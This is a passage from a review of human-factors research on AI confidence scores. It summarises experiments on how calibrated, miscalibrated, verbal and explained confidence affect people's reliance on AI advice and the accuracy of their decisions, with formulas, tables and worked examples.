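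In the groups that received advice, people's confidence in their final decisions was even closer to the AI's, with an average gap of 3 points compared with 8 for their initial answers. This is less worrying, because someone who adopts a well-calibrated AI's answer has good reason to adopt its confidence too.

To counter the shift, Li and colleagues suggest giving people feedback on their accuracy, or using social transparency to show how well humans do at similar tasks. They did not test the second suggestion, which would help users judge themselves, whereas a record of what colleagues did with the AI's advice helps users judge the advice.

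### Learning from experience what a score is worth

People can also learn what a score means by seeing how often predictions with that score are right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, the participant judged whether the AI was right, and the screen immediately showed the answer. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the scores related to the results.

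The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores meant something different in each. In the standard group, right answers mostly had scores above 50% and wrong ones below. The dividing line was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed group, a high score meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| Type of score | Correct judgements in trials 1–10 | Correct judgements in trials 41–50 |
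|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two main quantities:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here c is the confidence the AI displays, and v is the probability the user assigns to the AI being right. Both enter as log odds, which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the user's belief regardless of the score. Sensitivity to confidence, w, is how strongly that belief responds to a change in the score. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts every score as stated, one with w = 0 ignores the scores, and one with a negative w trusts the AI less as its score rises.

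After each trial the user compares the result g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the belief v, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the surprise:

b becomes b + α × (g − v)

w becomes w + β × (g − v) × log[c/(1 − c)]

The learning rates α and β determine how fast the user adjusts, and they can differ after right and wrong answers. According to the fitted model, people began with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7, so they took a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right. If such a person sees a score of 90%, she believes the AI has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI is then wrong and both learning rates are 0.2, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.31, and she will take the next score of 90% to mean only a 75% chance.

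In the overconfident group, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while average w rose to nearly 3. Based on these averages, participants would have interpreted a displayed score of 66% as a chance of over 70% at the start, but about 50% by the end. They had largely learned to correct the scores in their heads, much as a developer does with software.

In the group shown reversed scores, 44% of people never got reliably above chance (their accuracy in the last 20 trials was 60% or less), compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Their estimated w ended up near zero, so they had stopped believing the scores without discovering that they could reverse them.

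This qualifies the claim that a confidence score is only a number. The participants had no background on the AI, no explanation and no colleagues to ask, yet the scores meant something to most of them within about nine minutes. But the scores were unusually informative. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged whether the AI was right with 97% accuracy, and in the three groups without reversal, right answers almost always had higher scores than wrong ones. Real scores can be much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even a seller who has learned from experience that predictions scored 80% are usually right about 60% of the time can't tell from the score which client has a frozen budget.

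Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. It is an open question how often people get quick feedback in real work. Li and colleagues note that not every decision task provides it in real time, but they give no figure. Some jobs clearly do provide quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, where a forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. A seller may wait weeks for a client's answer, and even if the client signs, the seller doesn't know whether the client would have accepted a higher price. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Accounts staff who investigate only a program's alarms don't learn about the frauds it missed.

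Even with quick feedback, some kinds of case are too rare to learn from. A seller who handles 100 quotes a month sees 50 in about two weeks, but if only one a month goes to a foreign bank, seeing 50 of those takes more than four years. Pooling results from many users would help with both slow feedback and rare cases. The speed-dating experiments suggest that people would use a summary of pooled results, since participants changed their behaviour after seeing one screen of totals, without learning any individual result.

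### Percentages, words, frequencies and graphics

Users may find a format other than a percentage easier to interpret. In its guidebook, Google PAIR considers percentages risky because they require a good grasp of probability, and asks what a user should do differently at 85.8% than at 87%. Users could also mistake the guidebook's example of a general description, "This app categorizes images with 80% confidence on average", for a statement of accuracy, but they can't tell from it how many images the app gets right.

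Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" are easier to read than percentages, and Google PAIR advises designers to state what the user should do at each level. But the labels discard information. If "medium" covers everything from 30% to 70%, a user who should act above 50% cannot tell whether to act on a "medium" prediction. Whoever sets the boundaries in effect makes part of the decision without knowing how much a mistake would harm that user. A list of the most likely alternatives, which Google PAIR recommends especially when confidence is low, at least shows users what else to consider.

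Graphics can make a number easier to take in without explaining what it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that a Berlin newspaper printed the chance of rain on a dial every day but never said what the figure meant. People's skill with numbers also matters. In one experiment that He and colleagues review, people who were good with numbers could tell levels of risk apart with a ladder-shaped chart alone, while others could do so only when the chart came with familiar comparisons. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) likewise starts from the possibility that information about a model's performance helps some users more than others, depending on their knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning.

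Comparing a system's reliability with that of something familiar has had mixed results. In an experiment by He and colleagues, some participants read that the loan system was about as reliable as a weather forecast, French trains or a vaccine. People found the comparison more useful if they knew the subject, but it did not lead them to rely on the system more appropriately, and their answers were slightly worse than those of people who saw only the percentage. One participant distrusted the system because they distrusted week-ahead weather forecasts. Of the 57 people who disliked the comparisons, 14 said that the percentage had been clear enough. A second experiment with 248 people also found no improvement in reliance.

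Stating a figure as a frequency most directly answers the question "80% of what?". Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began saying that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious. For a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, the researchers propose adding that it rains in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction. Their survey did not test that wording, and a psychiatrist's impression is weak evidence that using frequencies works.

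The reasoning behind it is still sound, because a frequency always describes a particular set of cases. A pricing tool could display, "Of 50 earlier quotes to new clients with this score, 32 were right." A seller can see which cases the figure covers, how few there were, and that it comes from results rather than the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But the company can only display this if someone has recorded how the quotes turned out.

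## How showing confidence changes reliance and decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment on confidence scores. The researchers expressed each score as a frequency, telling people how many times out of ten the AI's prediction was correct for individuals similar to the one they were judging. This made people more selective about which predictions they trusted, but it didn't improve their decisions.

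### More selective trust without better decisions

In the first of two experiments, 72 people predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each fact they saw how many in ten people with that characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they completed 40 more in which they made a prediction, received information from the AI, and chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Their own predictions were right 65% of the time, and the AI's 75%.

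The half of participants who didn't see the AI's confidence used its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The half who saw it used the prediction considerably more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. This is good evidence that a bare score can make reliance more selective, which the speed-dating study of confidence scores could not test.

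Yet the people who saw the score did not give significantly more accurate final answers. With 36 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but Zhang and colleagues found a reason not to expect a large one. Participants also struggled with the cases in which the AI was unsure, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When they rejected an uncertain prediction, their own answer was usually no better. They already agreed with most of the AI's confident predictions, so the score changed few answers in those cases.

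Much depends on the user, as an invented example shows. A pricing tool gives 50 quotes a high confidence score and gets 90% of them right, and gives another 50 a low score and gets 60% right. Two sellers each follow the tool on the high-confidence quotes and set their own prices on the low-confidence ones.

| | Her own accuracy on high-scored quotes | Her own accuracy on low-scored quotes | Right prices if she always follows the tool | Right prices if she follows only high scores |
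|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 80% | 50% | 75 | 70 |
| Seller B | 64% | 80% | 75 | 85 |

Both sellers use the score as its designers intended, but seller A loses five right prices by doing so and seller B gains ten. Seller A would do better to follow the tool every time, and then she wouldn't need a score. In general, the most that a person can gain by letting the score decide between her own answer and the tool's is

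gain = Σ sₘ × max(hₘ, aₘ) − max(H, A)

Here sₘ is the share of cases at confidence level m, hₘ and aₘ are the person's and the tool's accuracy at that level, and H and A are their overall accuracies. The gain is zero if the tool is more accurate than the person at every level, as it was in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that the AI did not consider marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made no clear difference to how often people relied on the AI, and marital status may not have added much information. On ordinary test data, the AI was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it. The frozen budget in the earlier pricing example matters far more, but a seller who knows about it has to overrule the tool despite its high score.

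### Confident errors and hesitant correct answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. In the study, 184 people were asked to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, they saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time.

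On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the result, meaning a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points between the first and the final answer. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had a medium confidence label.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "well-calibrated", but calibration usually describes a whole set of scores, and even when scores are perfectly calibrated, one in five answers scored at 80% is wrong. To give high confidence to all its right answers and low confidence to all its wrong ones, a real system would need a perfect way to detect its own errors. The 20 points are therefore close to a best case. They also include the benefit of the advice itself, because nobody in the study received advice without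 a label. Everyone also got the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from how hard the puzzles were.

The study is better evidence of how strongly the labels steered people. The researchers used an index to compare how often people ended up wrong with how often they ended up right. The index is 1 when the two are equally common.

| First answer | AI's answer | AI's confidence | Index (higher means more wrong final answers) |
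|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | High | 0.46 |
| Right | Wrong | Low | 0.14 |
| Wrong | Right | High | 0.53 |
| Wrong | Right | Low | 5.96 |

Overconfident advice led more people to abandon right answers, though most kept them. Underconfident advice did more harm, because most people who started with a wrong answer stayed wrong when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence. People rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), although the confidence labels matched the results on only 8 of 15 puzzles.

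Li and colleagues' 2024 study of inflated and understated scores used "calibration" in a sense closer to the usual one. The study had 126 people decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants got about 65% right alone. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 12 of the 42 people in the 60% group recognised that the AI was underconfident, and 11 of the 42 in the 80% group recognised that it was overconfident. Most of the others in those groups thought the scores were about right.

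In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also saw after each photo whether the answers were right, and got overall results at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. The table shows how they used that knowledge on the next 30 photos.

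| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, without help | Advice adopted, with help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who learned that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. They had come to doubt the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

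Developers can also correct the scores instead of warning people about them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with forecasts of rain and predictions of whether borrowers would repay their loans. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration cut the forecasts' expected calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8%, but this was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. That isn't very surprising, because the researchers measured a correlation, which depends mainly on whether people become more willing to cancel as the forecast chance of rain rises. Calibration changes the numbers but largely keeps their order.

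Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the perceived probability w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

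With this formula, people perceive a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%, so the system should display about 90% to convey a 79% chance. But the displayed number is then no longer calibrated, and users who keep track of the results may conclude that the system exaggerates. People rated their trust in the system about the same for every version.

Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence made people's final answers more accurate. This doesn't have to contradict the results with city photos. If people ignore an adviser who is usually better than they are, getting them to follow the advice more often will help on balance, even though they will also accept more wrong advice. If they already follow it often enough, increasing their reliance will mostly add errors. A developer who inflates the scores has to know which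 situation the users are in, and may be showing the same inflated score to users in both.

### What confident errors do to later decisions

A misleading confidence score can also affect people's decisions about later, accurate scores. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 questions correctly and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the AI's confidence score was the main clue. After each bet, people saw whether the AI had been right.

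One group saw confidence scores that were informative throughout, between 45% and 85% when the AI was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. In a second group, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong with scores of 70% to 100%, and then the scores became informative again. People in the second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the first, and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 89%. After the five errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the first group. A third group saw five right answers with scores of 10% to 40% instead. Their bets fell less than the second group's, and they earned 4.2 cents per question.

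The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on bets. People who saw five had largely relearned how to use the score by the last 20 questions, when 90% of their judgements were correct, against 92% in the control group, but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). Confident errors in one subject, mathematics or trivia, also lowered bets on the other, though by less.

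Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of trust as long-term, but the experiment took less than seven minutes on average. Some of the participants' caution was reasonable, because they could not know that the misleading scores would stop after question 15. At work, a user who has seen five confident errors in a row should suspect that something is different and would want to find out what changed.

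### What readers infer from a chatbot's answer

Chatbots usually answer without showing a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The 301 participants read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

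People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more reliable than they were, and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on this task, where 0.5 is chance, while people's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The scores contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

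Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers without helping them judge whether those answers were right. The researchers had the models write long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence increased with each step in length, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). This matters when adding background to a confidence score, because extra text can persuade people even when it doesn't help them judge the answer.

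Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. To simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt when its internal confidence is low, they analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the confidence score. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Like the participants who predicted incomes, they could learn when to doubt the AI but did not have a better answer themselves.

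These models are old and got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Readers have less room to overestimate a model that is nearly always right, but its few errors may be even harder to spot.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines the risk of overreliance as the probability that people rely on a confidently worded answer, multiplied by the rate at which the model is overconfident. If people relied on 60% of such answers and the model were overconfident in 20% of them, the risk would be 12%. The researchers measured reliance in English, German, French and Japanese, with 45 bilingual participants per language, because readers may respond differently to the same degree of certainty in different languages. The formula assumes that people are as likely to rely on an overconfident answer as on a justified one. This assumption is pessimistic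 for experts but roughly right for the readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

More cautious wording would lower that product, but it can also discourage people from accepting good answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

The effects can also be very small. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%), while others saw only sources or no indicator. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated answers with high confidence as slightly more accurate than answers with low confidence (3.77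 against 3.62). They still leaned towards believing answers marked as low confidence. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust, but trust in the chatbot fell most after wrong answers shown with high confidence.

The indicators showed both high and low confidence for right and wrong answers alike, so they could not have helped anyone judge whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore measures how far an indicator sways people, not how useful an accurate one would be. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other people, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who thinks this way would rely on the score instead of doing the checking it is meant to encourage.

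In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and people could search the web and open links to check them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a score for each word.

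The single score made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often. Scores for each step had the same effects and also led people to check less. Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often. None of the three reliably improved people's accuracy. The researchers think the questions' difficulty may explain this. The quality of the scores may be another reason, since the researchers did not select answers for having good scores, and they note that current methods are often still overconfident about wrong answers.

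### When a score alone is enough

A score can improve decisions only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and people respond to the difference. The user also needs a better option when the score is low, though it doesn't have to be her own judgement. Seller A gets only half of the low-scored quotes right alone, but if she can ask a colleague who gets 80% of them right, she can use the score to choose which 50 quotes to ask about and end up with 85 right prices out of 100 instead of 75. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to use confidence in this way, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

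Calibration matters most when users take the confidence score at face value, as most people did with the city photos. It matters less when users get enough feedback to correct the scores themselves, as they did in the experiment by Li and Steyvers. Current language models are often poorly calibrated, and Michael and colleagues found them most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning.

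A seller could meet all these conditions by following the high scores and asking for help with the rest, without understanding any of the tool's predictions. That would count as success in most of these experiments, which measured agreement, accuracy or trust. Li and colleagues did ask people whether the AI's scores were too high or too low, which tests whether they understood the score but not whether they understood why a prediction was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour and did not measure people's idea of when the AI is likely to err. They suspect that scores alone may not give people a good idea of this, since users would have to work it out from repeated experience. The seller's rule works as long as her clients resemble the earlier ones, but it gives her no way to notice when they no longer do.

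## Adding background about the model, the subject and the case

To help users see when a confidence score may be wrong, designers can add background to the screen, such as how the tool works, why a factor matters or where the tool tends to fail. Researchers have tested several such additions, but only a few studies compared a confidence score plus background with the score alone.

### Background on an insurance price

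Bove and colleagues wrote background information for people getting a car insurance quote online. They started from a feature importance explanation laid out as cards, each showing one fact about the customer or the car and its effect on the price.

Above the cards, they explained how the system estimates a price, which personal details it uses and how to read the cards. On each card, they added a note from an actuary, a specialist in insurance risk, on how that factor can affect car insurance prices in general. A customer may see that her licence date raised the price without knowing why an insurer would care about it. They also added a card to make clear that the model ignored gender. The website asked for customers' gender to address them properly, and customers might suspect that it affected the price.

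In the online pilot, Bove and colleagues measured objective understanding, how well people felt they understood the explanation, and how useful they found it. They described the results as preliminary but saw hints that the background improved understanding.

The larger experiment began with 91 people aged 18 to 35. Excluding two who rated their own knowledge of AI or insurance too highly and nine who never used the interface left 80. Participants advised an imaginary customer, Marianne, who wanted to insure a car that she and her daughter drove. They marked each of 22 statements "true", "false" or "I don't know". The statements covered which facts affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the same fact would affect another customer differently.

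Half the participants had the background. Some people in each half could also explore the explanation by re-sorting the cards and looking up the price for other values, such as a different car model.

| Version of the screen | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cards | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with background | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards that people could explore | 14.32 | 4.27 |
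| Cards with both additions | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Across the two versions with background, people got an average of 15.49 answers right, compared with 14.34 without it. Their satisfaction was 4.68, compared with 3.96. The difference in satisfaction was clear (p = 0.0003), but the difference in understanding was less certain (p = 0.06). If the background had no effect, a gap in understanding at least this large would appear about 6% of the time.

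People may well have learned something from the background. The result is compatible with anything from no gain to about 2.4 more correct answers, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect a true gain of 1.15 answers about half the time. Even if the gain is real, it is modest. Participants could see the screen while they answered, and the added text listed the details that the model used, so they could look up some of the answers. People with background still missed more than six of the 22 questions, compared with about 11 for someone guessing at random.

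People's satisfaction did not reliably show how much they had learned. They were more satisfied when they could explore the explanation (4.53 against 4.11), but they answered slightly fewer questions correctly (14.68 against 15.13, a difference that could easily be chance). A company that asked customers which screen they preferred would probably choose the one with both additions, although people scored highest with background alone. Bove and colleagues suggest that insurance's reputation for opacity may explain part of the satisfaction, since customers who expect to learn nothing may welcome any openness.

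The sample was too small to compare the three kinds of background, so a company can't use the experiment to decide which to write first. Nobody in the experiment saw a confidence score or had to make a decision. The results are about how well people understand the explanation of a price, and they cannot show that background helps people interpret a confidence score.

### Background on the case at hand

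Background can also describe the case. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used data from 180 people who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten missions, they decided whether to land a probe, and an AI recommended going ahead or aborting. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

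All four groups saw six charts of the planned descent, and one group saw only these. Another group also saw three screens about the probe's position, the weather and the entry angle. A third also got a short explanation of the AI's recommendation, which named the charts that supported it, and the fourth got both the screens and the explanation.

People made the right decision about 80% of the time when they had the screens, the explanation or both, and about 70% of the time when they had neither. The three groups that had at least one did not differ significantly, so the screens and the explanation seem to have worked as substitutes. However, people who had only the explanation were slightly more inclined to switch to the AI's view. The explanation always supported the AI's recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. People who saw the screens were better at working out the conditions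 in which the AI failed, as one would expect, since the failures depended on the weather and the screens showed it.

The comparison is not entirely fair. People who saw the screens judged whether conditions were risky and then learned the AI's answer, which was always right, so they received correct advice as well as background. Srivastava and Feigh also took the data for two of the four groups, those with only the screens and those with no additions, from their earlier experiments, so they did not randomly assign participants across all four. People reported more mental effort when they had more information to consider.

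### Explaining the confidence score itself

Users may also want to know where a confidence score comes from. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, a review by Baker and Xiang (2023), describes a study of a self-driving car that calculated its confidence by comparing the current situation with earlier ones. Non-experts ranked several ways of wording this confidence by how useful they seemed. They preferred the text that combined the confidence level with general information about earlier situations. Texts with information about the current or future situation also ranked well, and the confidence level alone ranked last.

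This result comes close to the claim that a score is only a number, but it measures preference. Baker and Xiang give no sample size and mention no test of whether the preferred text helped people judge the car's decisions. In the chatbot experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them spot the wrong ones, so a preference for more text is weak evidence that the text helps. However, the preferred text included information about the earlier situations on which the car based its confidence, which gave readers an idea of the reference class behind the number.

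Another way to explain a score is to show what would change it. A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have to differ for the system to give a different result, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would have needed to earn to be approved. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study with 286 people, compared several kinds of explanation and reported benefits for counterfactuals and shortcomings for confidence scores. It treated the two as alternatives, whereas *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactuals to explain the confidence score.

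Suppose a model is 70% confident that an employee will leave, and a manager asks why it is not 40% or less. The method searches for an altered employee x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖ + |U(x′) − T|

Here x is the real employee, U(x′) is the model's confidence about the altered one, and T is the 40% level the manager asked about. The first term keeps the altered employee similar to the real one, and the second keeps the new confidence close to T. The new confidence must also be on the right side of T, and the prediction must stay the same.

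In one of the researchers' examples, the model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week earns less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. If the same person were a manager, the score would drop to 30.1%, but the prediction would stay the same.

Readers could easily misinterpret these percentages. Le and colleagues calculate confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so a score of 57.8% means probabilities of 78.9% and 21.1%. A score of 30.1% means the model gives its answer a 65% chance of being right, but a reader who took 30.1% as that chance would conclude that the model was probably wrong. Explaining what changes the score does not correct this mistake unless someone also explains what the score measures.

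The researchers ran one experiment on incomes and one on employees leaving, with 90 people in each. A third of the participants saw altered examples in a table, a third saw a graph of how the confidence changed with a single fact, and a third saw neither. In each of ten questions, they had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and kept the same score if they said they didn't have enough information.

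In both experiments, people with a table or a graph scored higher than people without an explanation. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports the effect sizes. In the income experiment, a randomly chosen person with a table would outscore a randomly chosen person without an explanation about 70% of the time (counting ties as half), and a person with a graph would do so about 81% of the time. In the other experiment, both figures were above 90%. The difference between tables and graphs was not significant.

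Participants given explanations also reported more trust, but part of this evidence is weak. For tables in the income experiment, the effect on trust (r = 0.21) was too small to reach the reported significance with 30 people in each group. This suggests the analysis counted each person's eight trust ratings as if they came from eight different people.

A more important limitation is that the comparison group saw no confidence scores but had to answer questions about confidence. The experiments show that people can learn from an explanation of a score, but not that an explained score is more useful than an unexplained one. Participants also never had to judge whether the model was right.

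Le and colleagues asked people to give reasons for their answers, which showed how people misunderstood such explanations. In the income experiment, 36 of the 42 classified errors among people shown tables came from reading the explanation backwards, for instance by picking the person with the lowest confidence. In the employee experiment, some categories, such as job level, appeared as numbers. Of the 41 errors about categories among people shown tables, 39 came from wrongly assuming that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number.

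One participant declined to answer a question about a laboratory technician because the table described a sales representative. The trend was the same for both jobs, so the participant got no point. But in the insurance experiment, similar caution was correct, because a fact that raises one customer's price may affect another's differently. Users can't tell from a single explanation whether it applies to the next case, so someone who knows the model has to tell them. The text that Bove and colleagues put above their cards is partly meant to do this.

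Counterfactual explanations can be uncertain. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, searched for changes that would lower a customer's insurance premium. For one flood insurance customer, moving belongings to the upper floors reduced the model's predicted loss ratio, a measure of expected losses, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the 80% upper bound of the new prediction was 0.56, higher than the original prediction. When they tested four methods of generating recommendations on synthetic driving data, at most 3.8% of each method's recommendations met their standard of reliability at 80% confidence. An insurer that explains a price with such recommendations may also have to give a measure of confidence in the explanation.

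### Telling users where a model is strong or weak

Developers can add figures on how well the model does with particular kinds of case, instead of explaining a score. *Why not both?* (2025), a study from the University of Edinburgh, tested this with 112 people, according to its methods section (the abstract gives 120). Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with advice from a model that was 75% accurate on the selected cases.

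One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence score. A third saw both plus the model's recall for each class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model classifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this plus feature importance explanations. After 12 practice cases with feedback, everyone judged 16 more, first alone and then with the model's help.

People who saw the confidence score ended up significantly more accurate than the model, while those who saw only the prediction did not. Adding recall or explanations to the score did not improve accuracy further. The groups with more information had done better before they saw any advice, which left them less room to improve.

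The recall figures seemed to change which advice people followed. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who knew it had a 91% success rate for lower incomes switched to a lower-income prediction 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the score. For higher-income predictions, where the model's record was poor, those who saw recall switched 41% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the score. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and each percentage is based on few decisions. There is also no sign that the more selective switching helped. Across all cases where people changed their answer, they were right 58% of the time with recall and 67% of the time with the score alone.

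The study also shows how easily background can mislead. It defines recall correctly but then treats it as the share of a class's predictions that are right, which can be a very different figure. The fraud program described earlier had a recall of 90% for fraud, but only 27% of its alarms were right, so a company that added the true figure of 90% to each alarm would mislead its staff.

At the end, participants answered nine questions about the model. Recall and confidence scores did not detectably improve their answers. People with explanations were better at naming the most important facts, working out which changes would alter a prediction, and predicting what the model would do. On one question about which fact had mattered most for a particular person, 64% of them answered correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did. But they were no better at recognising when the model was wrong.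 When they and the model were both confident, their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's advice.

The gain in understanding calls for some caution. The researchers admitted people to the group with explanations only if they answered at least two of three questions about such explanations correctly, and did not screen the other groups this way. People's own ratings were again a poor guide to how well they understood the model, since those who saw only predictions rated their understanding about as highly as those who had the explanations.

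In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people an accuracy figure for a much narrower group of cases. They used data on 196,665 Californians to train a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000, which was 80% accurate on new cases. They then trained a decision tree to predict where the model would be right or wrong. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, and they calculated the model's accuracy for each group. A user might see an overall accuracy of 80% and an accuracy of 82.5% "for similar individuals".

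Each of the study's 272 participants made 40 predictions after ten practice ones, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. One group worked without the AI. The other groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with its stated accuracy of 80%, a confidence score, or its accuracy for similar people. The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose half of these because the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were misleadingly high.

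The table shows the odds of following the AI relative to the group that saw only predictions. The odds are the number of times people followed the AI for each time they did not. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high as in that group.

| What people saw with the prediction | Correct decisions | Odds when the AI was right | Odds when it was wrong but its figures were high | Odds when it was wrong and its figures were low |
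|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (uncertain) | 1.4 (uncertain) |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

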